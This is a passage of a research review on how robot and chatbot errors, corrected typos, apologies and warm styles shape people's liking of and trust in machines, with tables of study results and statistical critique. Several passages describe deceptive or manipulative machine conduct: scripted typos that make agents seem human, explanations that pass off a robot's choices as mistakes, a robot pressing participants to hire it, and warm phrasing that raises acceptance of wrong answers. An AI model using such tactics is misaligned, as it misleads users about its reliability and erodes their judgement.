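Researchers now seem less interested in the charm of errors than in how robots and people recover from them. Mirnig and colleagues wrote in 2017 that imperfections could make any social actor, human or robotic, more likeable. The 2026 editorial by Giuliani and colleagues, who include Mirnig and Salem, makes no such claim. It presents errors as a source of misunderstanding and social awkwardness, and as a chance for robots to learn. The only finding about liking that it reports is the drop in the simulated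 house move. *Errors, Mistakes and Failures in Humans and Robots* (Wallbridge, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) announces a workshop that likewise treats errors as a problem for users' safety and trust.

One of the experiments in the 2026 collection suggests a different way that people come to like robots. Stedtler and colleagues watched people play noughts and crosses with a humanoid robot called Epi, which sometimes stopped moving or failed to handle its pieces. The players helped it with physical repairs and offered it what the editorial calls "emotional care". People often grow fond of things they look after. But someone who has just had to help a robot through a simple game has little reason to defer to its judgement, so this kind of fondness might not lead to trust.

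### A slip of the tongue

The robot error most like a chatbot's corrected typo is a slip of the tongue. In *A Robot's Slip of the Tongue*, Gompei and Umemuro (2015) had 44 students at a Japanese university chat with a NAO robot about hot pots and stews for two or three minutes on each of two days. On one of the days, the robot made four slips. In one, it said *akatatai* instead of *atatakai* ("warm") and then corrected itself, much as the quiz writer's chatbot corrected "Columbia".

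The students rated the robot on 25 pairs of adjectives, which the researchers grouped into six impressions, and filled in a questionnaire about trust. The clearest change was that the slips made the robot seem less sincere (p < .01), an impression that combined adjectives such as "considerate" and "friendly". The slips had no significant effect on favourability, which included "cute" and "good".

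The evidence in favour of the faulty robot concerns familiarity, or how approachable it seemed. Students who met the flawless robot first found the faulty one somewhat more familiar, while those who met the faulty robot first saw no difference. Gompei and Umemuro infer that a robot should avoid slips at a first meeting but might benefit from some later on. The statistical support is weak (p < .10). People might also find any robot more familiar on the second day, and the study could not measure this effect because no group met the flawless robot twice. If slips and a second meeting each raised familiarity a little, the two effects would add up for students who met the faulty robot second and cancel out for those who met it first. The timing of the slips would then not matter.

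The researchers also divided the students by their attitudes to robots in twelve different ways, and tested whether slips affected familiarity in each of the 24 groups. They found an effect in two of the groups, again at p < .10. Chance alone would produce two or three such results at that threshold.

Unlike the teams in Salzburg and Bielefeld, Gompei and Umemuro also asked about trust, and they found that the robot's slips did not change it significantly. With 44 students, they could have missed a small change. A robot that misspoke and corrected itself seemed at most a little more familiar, and somewhat less sincere.

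## Do typos and self-corrections help a chatbot?

Unlike the robot in the conversation about hot pots, a chatbot can't stumble over its words, but it can mistype a word and correct it in the next message. Bluvstein and colleagues studied such corrected typos in experiments with 3,399 participants. They first ran a pilot study, in which participants predicted that customers would be much less interested in chatting with a service agent who made and corrected typos. Only 18% could think of a situation in which typos might help.

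In Study 1A, 385 people chatted with "Angela", a simple program that interviewed them about their lives. The researchers called Angela a "research agent" without saying whether it was a person or a machine. With about half of the participants, Angela typed "helo" followed by "*help", and later "talking" followed by "*taking". Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how human Angela seemed, including whether it would get a joke and whether it ever got tired. Research assistants did the typing in Study 1B, and a program did it in Study 2. In Studies 1C and 3, participants only saw a greeting from a phone company's service agent, which in one version misspelt "else" as "esle" and corrected it.

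| | Humanness, no typo | Humanness, corrected typo | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat with a program (1A) | 3.27 | 3.99 | 0.47 |
| Live chat with a person (1B) | 3.58 | 4.31 | 0.47 |
| Live chat with a program (2) | 3.45 | 4.07 | 0.36 |
| Greeting only, identity unclear (1C) | 2.73 | 5.15 | 1.45 |
| Greeting only, identity unclear (3) | 3.14 | 4.97 | 1.34 |
| Greeting only, known to be a person (3) | 3.78 | 5.30 | 1.10 |
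| Greeting only, known to be a chatbot (3) | 2.53 | 3.25 | 0.60 |

Corrected typos made the agent seem more human every time. When people did not know what they were dealing with, the effect was about three times as large after a greeting as after a live conversation. A greeting gives people little besides the typo to judge by, so the live conversations are probably a better guide to everyday use. Knowing that the agent was a chatbot also more than halved the effect. The researchers did not test live conversations with a known chatbot, which is how most people use ChatGPT, and the effect there could be smaller than any in the table.

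Seeming human is different from being likeable or trustworthy. The rating closest to trust was helpfulness, which measured how likely participants thought the agent was to understand them and solve their problem. Among people who saw only a greeting, the corrected typo raised this rating from 4.02 to 5.12 in Study 1C and from 4.10 to 4.59 in Study 3. Those agents had not yet helped with anything, so people had no good reason to expect more of them. In the live chat of Study 1A, the rise from 4.70 to 4.91 was not significant. The researchers suspect that participants found Angela's helpfulness hard to judge because the chatbot asked questions but solved no problems.

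The typos may also have counted against the agent. Bluvstein and colleagues calculated how much of the change in helpfulness came from the agent seeming more human. In Study 1A that part was 0.51 points, but the total difference was only 0.21, which leaves about −0.3 for everything else. So if two agents had seemed equally human, participants would have found the one with typos slightly less helpful. Study 3 leaves almost the same remainder (0.49 − 0.84 = −0.35). But participants rated humanness and helpfulness in the same questionnaire, and Angela may have seemed human to them because it seemed helpful.

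In further analyses, corrected typos fairly consistently made the agent seem warmer and made people say they were more willing to take its recommendations. The result about recommendations is the most relevant to misplaced trust, but it covers only what people said they would do, and none of the agents gave them a wrong answer to accept or reject.

### Why other experiments found that typos do harm

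Study 2 also tested an agent that left its typos uncorrected. Its humanness rating was 3.50, barely above the 3.45 for an agent that made no typos. Bluvstein and colleagues argue that correcting a typo suggests an attentive mind that cares how it comes across, which people don't expect of a machine. A simpler explanation is that people overlook typos unless a correction draws attention to them. Of the 173 people who saw uncorrected typos, 66 could not identify them afterwards, compared with 23 of the 156 who saw corrected ones. But the results were the same when the researchers excluded everyone who could not identify the typos.

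In other experiments, typos made chatbots seem less human. Bührke, Brendel and colleagues asked 228 people to book an electric bike through a German-language chatbot (*Is Making Mistakes Human?*, 2021). One version was plain. The other introduced itself as Laura, used emoticons and paused as if it were typing, although it said at the start that it was not human. Uncorrected typos such as "Heloo" and "hannovr" lowered Laura's humanness score from 6.50 to 5.76 and weakened people's sense of human contact. Laura's service quality rating fell from 5.41 to 5.02, but the drop was not statistically significant. Typos in the plain version had no significant effect on any of these ratings. In their comments, participants blamed the developer for the typos, and one called typing errors "a sign of unprofessionalism".

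Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2018), in *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot*, found that typos made a "chatbot" seem less human, though a researcher was actually operating it. According to Bluvstein and colleagues, the typos also made it seem less socially attractive and less intelligent. Social attraction is close to likeability, so this is evidence that typos can make a machine less endearing.

Correction can explain why typos helped in one group of experiments and not in the others. It doesn't explain why they did harm in the others, because the uncorrected typos in Study 2 made no difference. Part of the reason may be that Bührke and colleagues' questionnaire counted seeming competent and conscientious as part of seeming human, and a chatbot that leaves "hannovr" uncorrected seems neither. The number of typos may also matter. Angela made two in a ten-question conversation, while the bike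 chatbots made them at several steps of a six-step booking. Laura had also just announced that it was not human, so users may well have taken a typo like "Heloo" as a sign of bad programming rather than a slip of the finger.

Corrections that fix nothing may also impress people. *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024) tested three versions of a ChatGPT-based agent that chatted about hobbies. One replied quickly, one typed hesitantly, and one typed hesitantly and edited its own text on screen. The software chose the edits at random, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The researchers recruited 20 people but could analyse results from only 11. Human-likeness ratings averaged 2.91 out of 5 for the self-editing agent, 2.46 for the quick one and 1.73 for the one that only hesitated, but none of the differences was significant. Six of the 11 people liked the self-editing agent best. If people chose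 at random, six or more would pick it about one time in eight.

Zhou and Hu suggest that self-editing makes an agent seem more trustworthy, but none of their eight rating questions was about trust. In written comments, participants took the self-editing as a sign of intelligence and of an ability to correct errors, although the agent was only shuffling words at random. One also found the agent's attempt to seem human "creepy".

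### When the error is a false statement

The typos in these experiments misled no one, and Bluvstein and colleagues write that it is unclear whether incorrect information would have a similar effect. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Biswadeep Sen and Yi-Chieh Lee's experiment with the chatbot Drew, comes closer to testing this. They recruited 120 people for a conversation of about 15 minutes. Drew first made small talk and shared a few details about itself, such as a love of Italian food. It then told people a common health myth, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, one group got a correction from Drew, another from a web page and the third from a second chatbot, Dr. Kerry.

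| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

Participants rated Drew significantly higher, by about 0.6 standard deviations, when it corrected itself. The small differences in belief were not significant. The statistics imply that the analysis covered only 102 of the 120 participants, and the paper does not account for the other 18. Judging by the correlations it reports, seven people are missing from each of the groups that a chatbot corrected and four from the web-page group. Because the losses were fairly even, they probably did not cause the difference in ratings.

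No group used a version of Drew that had been right from the start, and participants rated its trustworthiness only at the end. The experiment therefore can't show that an error followed by a correction makes people trust a chatbot more than no error would. Self-correction probably just reduced trust in Drew less than the other corrections did. Sen and Lee also had no group in which the myth went uncorrected. People in such a group would probably have trusted Drew as much as anyone did, since they would not have known that it had misinformed them.

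The experiment hints at how fondness can mislead people. A participant in the web-page group recalled that Drew had seemed credible, but "that was probably because he was so pleasant". Someone in the Dr. Kerry group concluded that Drew had been friendly to cover up its lies. Being likeable may therefore help a chatbot until someone else exposes its error, and then make matters worse.

When Drew corrected itself, people who had confided in it more tended to change their minds more (r = .38). The other two groups showed almost no such relationship. The difference from the Drew group was statistically significant for the Dr. Kerry group, but the same test gives only p = .09 for the web-page group. (The paper also reports that four measures of people's connection with Drew explained 82.5% of the variation in how far they changed their minds, but this figure appears to come from a regression without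 an intercept, which greatly inflates it.) If the link is real, rapport helped people accept the truth here, but it might equally help a chatbot replace a true belief with a false one.

### Apologies, explanations and jokes

In the online survey for *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010), people liked a service robot more after a mistake if it apologised. Unlike Sen and Lee's experiment, the survey included an error-free comparison. The 317 participants watched a short video of a robot, then read a scenario in which someone with an injured knee asks it for a Coke. The robot brings either a Coke or a Sprite, and in one version it apologises for the mistake. Participants rated the robot from 1 to 5.

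| | Liking | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right drink | 3.34 | 3.81 |
| Wrong drink, no apology | 3.41 | 2.86 |
| Wrong drink, apology | 3.72 | 3.01 |

The mistake lowered trust in the robot by almost a full point but did not lower liking. The apology raised liking significantly, but the smaller rise in trust was not significant. The apologetic robot ended up at least as well liked as the one that had brought the right drink, but much less trusted. The last row comes from a separate analysis, so its comparison with the first is only approximate. In this case, liking did not lead to trust. But everyone knew that the robot had made a mistake, whereas the quiz writer does not know about hers. Participants were also judging a written story about someone else's drink.

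In some versions, Lee and colleagues also had the robot warn beforehand that it might have trouble telling Coke from other sodas. Among people who then read about the mistake, the warning significantly raised both liking, from 3.28 to 3.61, and trust, from 2.73 to 3.01. Unlike an apology, the warning comes early enough for Chris to know which errand to check.

Later research suggests that apologies repair trust in robots, but only slightly. A meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, described by the University of Michigan School of Information, found that attempts to repair trust had a small effect overall and that apologies and explanations worked best. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that an apology largely restored people's opinion of how the robot communicated, but only partly restored their belief in its competence. That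 seems sensible, since an apology is better evidence of politeness than of skill. The same study found that people regained more trust if the robot offered evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace, or let them verify its results.

Apologies and other verbal responses help even less when the errors continue. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot repeatedly broke people's trust, and none of its apologies, denials, promises or explanations fully restored it. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study in which people lost more trust in a robot that promised to improve and then failed again than in one that had not responded to its first failure.

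The explanation that repairs the most trust need not be the true one. *When Robots Say No* also describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed the failure on external factors. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), people ran into a hazard with a human or robotic partner. If the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, people's opinions of its ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered, but if it explained that it had knowingly chosen the fastest route despite the risk, only their opinion of its ability recovered. A company that cared only about winning back trust would therefore have a reason to pass off its machine's choices as mistakes. Apologies may also work best on people who least need encouragement to trust, since *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that people with a strong general tendency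 to trust were more receptive to them.

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of chatbot apology. The 162 participants followed conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, catches a chatbot in an error. They then chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that sympathised with her and one that explained the error. Overall, they preferred the explanation. They preferred sympathy when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice and she suspected sexism, partly because the explanation sounded like an excuse. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference to a journal article. Participants were less willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after an invented reference than after a wrong reservation time. The experiment compared preferences, so it can't show whether any of the apologies would make people trust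 or rely on the chatbot more.

After a mistake, a humorous apology might make people like a machine more than a solemn one would. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, cite studies in which humorous responses to failure improved customers' attitudes to service robots. They have designed an experiment to test whether humour also restores trust, but have no results yet. They plan to have 160 people sort boxes with a simulated warehouse robot that either delivers a box late or fetches the wrong one, then apologises with or without humour. They expect the humorous apology to restore more trust after a late delivery, but to lose its advantage or even backfire after the robot fetches the wrong box, which is the more serious error. If they are right, humour would help only when the mistake is small, as is supposed to be true of the pratfall effect.

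### When is a correction a sign of reliability?

One participant in Sen and Lee's experiment trusted the self-correcting chatbot Drew because, they wrote, it "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". That would be a good reason if it were true, but the researchers had planned both the myth and the correction. Drew had learned nothing and was no more reliable than in the groups where someone else corrected it. Angela's typos and corrections were also scripted.

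A correction is informative only if the chatbot is more likely to revise wrong answers than right ones. The edits in Zhou and Hu's experiment were random, so they don't meet this condition. The correction also has to concern the ability being judged, because a program that reliably catches its own spelling mistakes may be unable to check its claims about elephants and mirrors.

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 out of 100 answers wrong, then corrects eight of them and never alters a right one. Of the 92 answers it leaves alone, two are wrong, or about 2%. Someone who knew this could reasonably check those answers less than the answers of a chatbot that made the same 10 mistakes and corrected none. But a user can't learn this from the conversation, because she sees only the errors the chatbot catches. If it corrects itself twice in an afternoon, it may have made two mistakes or twenty.

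Frequent corrections may even be a bad sign. A chatbot that makes 20 mistakes in 100 answers and corrects 12 of them leaves eight errors, while one that makes five and corrects none leaves five, even though it never appears to check its work. To tell which is more accurate, someone has to check the answers the chatbots did not correct.

Better performance is stronger evidence of reliability than a correction is. Sen and Lee cite research by Pareek and colleagues in which an AI system demonstrably improved after an update, and people then trusted it more than they had at the start. That added trust is reasonable if the improvement is real.

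People can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a chatbot's correction. In the experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, a chatbot gives Alice a reference, which she looks up and finds doesn't exist. In one version, the chatbot tells her that it makes mistakes because it generates responses from patterns in its training data "without realtime verification", then offers another reference. This time Alice replies that it sounds right and thanks the chatbot. The second reference is genuine, but the chatbot's explanation gives her good reason to look it up too.

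## When a machine errs, does trust follow liking?

People can notice that a robot is faulty, say that they trust it less, and still do what it asks. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, had people visit a home with a companion robot. The robot worked properly for some visitors, but for others it had trouble finding its way and gave faulty replies. It then asked visitors to do odd things, such as throw away letters, water a plant with orange juice, or log in to a laptop with a password and disclose confidential information. Visitors who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied about as often as the others. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, report that 27 of the 40 visitors poured the juice and that none of them cited the robot's authority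 as a reason.

Forty people are too few to show that the faults made no difference to compliance. If half of them met each robot, the experiment could not reliably have detected a difference in compliance smaller than about 40 percentage points. Compliance did depend on whether the effects of a request could be undone, so people seem to have thought more about what the robot was asking them to do than about how well it worked.

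*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a staged emergency in which the danger seemed greater. According to Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. It led some volunteers into the wrong room first and circled it twice. With several others it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Then the hallway filled with artificial smoke and a fire alarm sounded.

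According to Washburn and colleagues, every participant in the main trials went towards the unfamiliar exit that the robot pointed to, including those it had just led astray. Only a third had noticed that they could leave by the door they came in through. Participants refused to follow the robot only in later trials, in which it had never worked or it pointed into a dark room blocked by a couch.

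Washburn and colleagues think people comply in such experiments because they have already agreed to take part. They cite a 1966 experiment by Freedman and Fraser in which housewives who had answered a telephone survey were twice as likely to let a team of five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify household products. If so, a visitor who pours juice on a plant is cooperating with the experiment and may not trust the robot at all.

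In their own experiment, students followed a delivery robot around a university library. On one route it waited for a minute in front of an emergency exit, and nobody opened the door. But the robot only made a sound, and participants weren't sure what they were supposed to do, so this is poor evidence of distrust. When it nudged the door instead, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it.

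Faults also reduced compliance in a later experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, in which a robot guided people out of a simulated maze against the clock. *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust* (Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, 2019) reports that people were less willing to follow a robot that had been too slow or had failed entirely. So a robot's failures sometimes change what people do, but people can still comply after their stated trust has fallen sharply. All of these experiments tested whether people would obey a robot, whereas the quiz writer has to decide whether to believe a statement. She may be more critical of an answer than of a request.

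### A dropped egg

The best evidence that a pleasant manner makes up for errors comes from *Believing in BERT* (2016). In a mock kitchen in Bristol, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues asked 21 people to choose between three versions of a humanoid robot assistant, BERT2, which handed them polystyrene eggs for an imaginary omelette. BERT A was silent and dropped nothing. BERT B was also silent, but dropped an egg and then tried another way of handing it over. BERT C could talk, and after dropping an egg it apologised with an exaggerated sad expression and said it would try something different.

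| | BERT A (silent, no error) | BERT B (silent, dropped an egg) | BERT C (expressive, dropped an egg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the job by | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.00 | 2.66 |

Most people chose BERT C, although working with it took about 50% longer. They trusted it significantly more than BERT B, but not significantly more than BERT A (a difference of 0.09 points). Hamacher's popular account for Robohub, *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016), suggests that an expressive robot will probably earn more trust "even if it makes mistakes". The results support this when BERT C is compared with BERT B, the silent robot that dropped an egg, but not when it is compared with BERT A, the silent robot that didn't.

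Charm may not be the reason BERT C regained the trust that BERT B lost by dropping the egg. BERT C asked whether people were ready before it let go of anything. One participant said that with the silent robots "there is a nervousness about when I should be holding out my hand". Knowing what a robot is about to do is a good reason to trust it. The experiment also didn't include an expressive robot that kept hold of everything, so it can't show whether the accident made BERT C more or less appealing.

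People's feelings about BERT C did not always decide their choice. At the end, the robot asked each participant whether it had got the job. One woman said yes because she felt unable to say no, but then chose BERT A on the questionnaire. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on a notepad. But a third said he would probably be more forgiving in later tasks because the robot had shown emotion. His response is closer to what one might fear from an endearing mistake.

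A more recent study, *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026), tested 59 young adults with engineering backgrounds on two tasks, one with a mobile robot and one with a robot arm. The polite versions greeted people, offered them choices and avoided imposing on them. The strict versions did none of this, though they weren't rude. In both tasks, people rated a strict robot that made no errors more positively than a polite one that did. They rated the polite robot that made no errors highest.

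This seems to conflict with the preference for BERT C, but a robot's politeness doesn't help people know when to hold out a hand. The participants also differed. Kumar and colleagues limit their conclusion to practical tasks and technically proficient users, whereas Hamacher and colleagues recruited people aged 22 to 72, about half of whom had never dealt with a robot. Even so, Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which older adults preferred friendly robots but friendliness did not offset the harm done by errors.

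### Liked more, trusted less

Flook and colleagues measured liking and trust in the same experiment and found that they moved in opposite directions. In the first of two studies, 100 people built a large toy from plastic nuts and bolts, following a robot's instructions. For some, the robot's arm knocked parts off the table, an accident like the quiz contestant's spilled coffee. For others, the robot gave a wrong instruction at the start that made the last step impossible. A third group worked with a robot that made no errors.

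People liked the robot that knocked parts off the table better than the one that made no errors (p = .046). But they gave the robots that erred lower trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 (p = .03). A randomly chosen person from the error-free group would have given a higher trust rating than one from the groups that saw an error about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers call this a large effect, but it corresponds to only about half a standard deviation. Neither result would remain significant after a correction for the number of tests they ran, and errors did not significantly change how willing people were to work with the robot again. Still, the results match the survey about the robot that brought the wrong drink, where a mistake lowered trust but not liking.

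The second study used distance as a measure of trust. Sixty people stood three metres from Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. Those who had just seen it knock over a pile of objects walked closer to it than those who had seen no error, but they told it to stop earlier when it drove towards them. A clumsy robot may be less intimidating to walk up to, but people may still not want it to control the approach. The robot's approach is the better test of trust, because the person depends on what the robot does only when the robot is the one moving.

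### Does charm protect a robot that errs?

If charm protects a machine, people should lose less trust in a lively robot than in a dull one when both make the same errors. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* with 50 men, who each spent about two and a half hours with the robot Pepper. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, half of the men met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met a motionless Pepper that spoke from the same script. A hidden operator controlled both.

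The men talked with Pepper in three rounds. In each, they chose which of three items would be most useful for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one they had not chosen. They also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change their ranking. In the first two rounds Pepper stayed on topic and gave sound reasons. In the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

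Both versions of Pepper lost trust and influence in the third round. The expressive Pepper had engaged the men more, but this did not protect it from these losses. Influence, measured by how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, according to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*.

It is less certain whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and further. The researchers' article, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), makes the same claim in its headline, but the text is more cautious. It reports that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not Pepper was expressive, and that expressiveness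 changed how the men's brains responded. When the lively Pepper erred, but not when the motionless one did, activity rose in a region that monitors uncertainty and broken norms, and in another that people use to work out what others intend.

The researchers also measured oxytocin, a hormone often linked with affection, in the men's saliva. It rose when either robot made errors. With the expressive Pepper, the men with more oxytocin trusted the robot less and took its advice less often, so the hormone seemed to accompany suspicion rather than fondness. This is less surprising given the doubts about whether oxytocin increases trust. *How factors of the therapeutic alliance interact with oxytocin neurotransmission in psychotherapy*, a review of psychotherapy research, cites a failed attempt to replicate that effect and an earlier review that found no robust evidence for it.

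The chain from brain activity to hormone to distrust comes from exploratory analyses, and correlations among some 25 men can't show that one caused the next. Pepper also made its errors only in the last round, when the men may have been tired. Topoglu and colleagues checked the pattern with the order counterbalanced and found what they describe as small support for it.

They favour the explanation that a lively manner leads people to expect a competent social partner. An interruption looks like a malfunction when the robot is motionless, but rude when it nods and makes eye contact. If so, charm raises the standard by which people judge a machine, and an error damages trust at least as much as it would without the charm.

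But the men had good reason to follow Pepper less, because its arguments had become worse, and they might have done so even if their trust had not changed. They could also easily tell that something was wrong, so the results count against the idea that charm excuses errors people notice. However, Pepper made no errors like the one about elephants, which the quiz writer did not notice.

### Failures that look like success

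People's confidence in a robot may depend on how a failure looks. In the betting study mentioned earlier, *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, a robot arm was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. In the slip, its gripper did not open, so it pushed the bottle. In the lapse, it reached for the bottle and froze for 15 seconds. In the mistakes, it smoothly put a reusable thermos or a stapler in the bin, or a marker pen in a mug.

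Before and after watching a video, each of the 326 participants bet $2 of their fee on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers turned these answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). Because money was at stake, the score comes closer to measuring reliance than a trust questionnaire does. It fell most after the slip and the lapse and hardly changed after the thermos went into the bin, but the evidence for a difference between types of failure was weak. Flook and colleagues found no significant difference between clumsy accidents and wrong decisions or judgements in either of their studies.

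The thermos mistake did so little damage partly because many people did not notice it. Of those who watched that video, 42% thought the robot had succeeded, though the water bottle was still on the table. The researchers had planned to test only this mistake, but added the stapler and marker mistakes after seeing how many people missed it. Other viewers recognised the error but gave the robot credit for handling objects well. One person who saw the stapler go into the bin was still confident in the robot's abilities, but less sure that it would pick up the right item next time.

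A chatbot's false statement resembles these mistakes, whereas a typo resembles a slip. The chatbot types "Asian elephants" as fluently as it would have typed "bottlenose dolphins". If people judge chatbots as they judged this robot arm, a typo could lower their confidence in a chatbot more than a false answer would, even though the false answer is much better evidence that the chatbot gets facts wrong.

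### Giving up on a machine

A typo might then lead people to trust a chatbot too little. The best-known evidence of this is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In five experiments, people bet on forecasts made by either a statistical model or a person, such as predictions of how well business students would do. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

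Later work limits this finding. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible if people start with high expectations of algorithms and lower them when they see an error. In 2018, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

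People seem much less likely to abandon a chatbot over a typo. In the 2015 experiments, the models made errors in their forecasts, participants learned the right answers, and they could turn to a human forecaster instead. A typo doesn't make an answer wrong, and without the chatbot the quiz writer would have to look everything up. A chatbot also gives reasons, while a forecasting model gives only a number. Most of the students mentioned earlier switched to an assistant's fifth answer even after learning that it had argued for four wrong ones. Pepper also gave reasons, but it lost more than half its influence after they stopped making sense.

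### When is a mistake a useful warning?

It can be reasonable to trust a machine less after it makes errors. How much a typo should worry a user depends on whether chatbots that make typos also get more facts wrong. Suppose half of all chatbots are careful and get 5% of answers wrong, and the other half are careless and get 20% wrong. A user who doesn't know which kind she has should expect 12.5% of its answers to be wrong. If careless chatbots are three times as likely to make a typo, a user who sees one should think it 75% likely that her chatbot is careless, and expect about 16% of its answers to be wrong. If both kinds make typos equally often, or if a designer has scripted the typos, a typo is no evidence of carelessness and she should still expect 12.5%.

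Even an uninformative typo might remind the user in the earlier example that chatbots make mistakes, but whether her decisions improve depends on how she responds. She rejected 5% of the chatbot's 90 right answers and accepted half of its 10 wrong ones, making 9.5 bad decisions. If the reminder only made her warier, halving the odds that she accepted any answer, she would accept 3.3 wrong answers instead of 5 but reject 8.6 right ones instead of 4.5. Her bad decisions would rise to 11.9. If the reminder made her check the answers, so that the odds halved only for wrong ones, her bad decisions would fall to 7.8. None of the robot experiments counted both kinds of bad decision, so they can't show which response is more common.

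They do give some idea of when an error is likely to put people on their guard. *A matter of consequences* describes one study in which 154 people responded to an interactive story about a robot, and another in which six people met a real robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors damaged trust more if they came at the beginning and had severe consequences. A typo has almost no consequences, so it may be too trivial to make people wary. Several typos might make them warier, since Flook and colleagues cite a 2003 finding by Corritore, Kracher and Wiedenbeck that several less severe errors damaged trust more than one severe error.

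A bad start can also make a machine seem better later. The Pepper study's lead author had people work with robots on four consecutive days for his doctoral dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026). Those who began with a faulty robot reported more rapport when they switched to one that worked. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, participants' trust in a robot fell after a block of trials without errors, then rose after they experienced failures. The researchers had not expected this. Growing familiarity with the robot might explain the rise, but not the earlier fall.

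Some people don't treat errors as evidence about a machine. Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024), in *Do Mistakes Matter?*, had a robot feed people and sometimes made it miss their mouths or drop food on them. Ten younger adults trusted it less after the errors began, and their trust stayed low. Nine older adults, with a median age of 83, showed no significant change, although the researchers had expected errors to affect them more. The older adults had no experience with robots and tended to judge this one by things like its cost or the ethics of using it. With so few people, the difference is only suggestive, but someone who judges a chatbot mainly by its personality might also learn little from its errors.

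The effect of seeing a machine err also fades. After the first video in the betting study, everyone watched the robot arm put the bottle in the bin twice. By then, 95% of participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. Those who had first seen it fail were still a little less confident than the rest (3.88 against 4.58), but more confident than before they had seen it do anything. Two successes are some evidence that the arm works, and these participants could see where the bottle went. The quiz writer can't tell which of the chatbot's answers are right unless she looks them up, so if she doesn't, a plausible wrong answer will restore her confidence after a typo just as well as a right one.

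## Do people check a likeable chatbot less carefully?

How pleasantly the chatbot talks to the quiz writer may affect whether she looks anything up. Yazan and colleagues, whose experiment supplied her questions, tested this with 199 people. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown next to a chatbot's answer, which was right for three of them. They had to wait ten seconds before moving on, and afterwards they had to report which option the chatbot had chosen, so most must have read its answer. They could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source, including other chatbots. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

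Some participants used a neutral chatbot and others a warm one. The researchers made the warm answers by having a chatbot rewrite the neutral ones with emojis and emotional words. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. The facts stayed the same, so the warm chatbot's first answers were as accurate as the neutral one's. They might have been less accurate if a company had trained a model to be warm.

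The table shows how the warm style changed the odds of various actions. The intervals follow from the standard errors that the researchers report.

| What the person did | Odds with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 2.05 | 1.08–3.92 | .030 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 1.93 | 0.97–3.84 | .057 |
| Chose the correct option although the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.42–1.35 | .347 |
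| Visited a source without AI | 0.55 | 0.10–3.1 | .502 |
| Visited another AI source | 1.27 | 0.28–5.8 | .751 |
| Wrote to the chatbot | 0.49 | 0.09–2.5 | .388 |

In the researchers' model, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement with wrong answers (coefficient 0.72; e^0.72 ≈ 2.05). Fondness had the same effect in the earlier example of a user who receives 100 answers.

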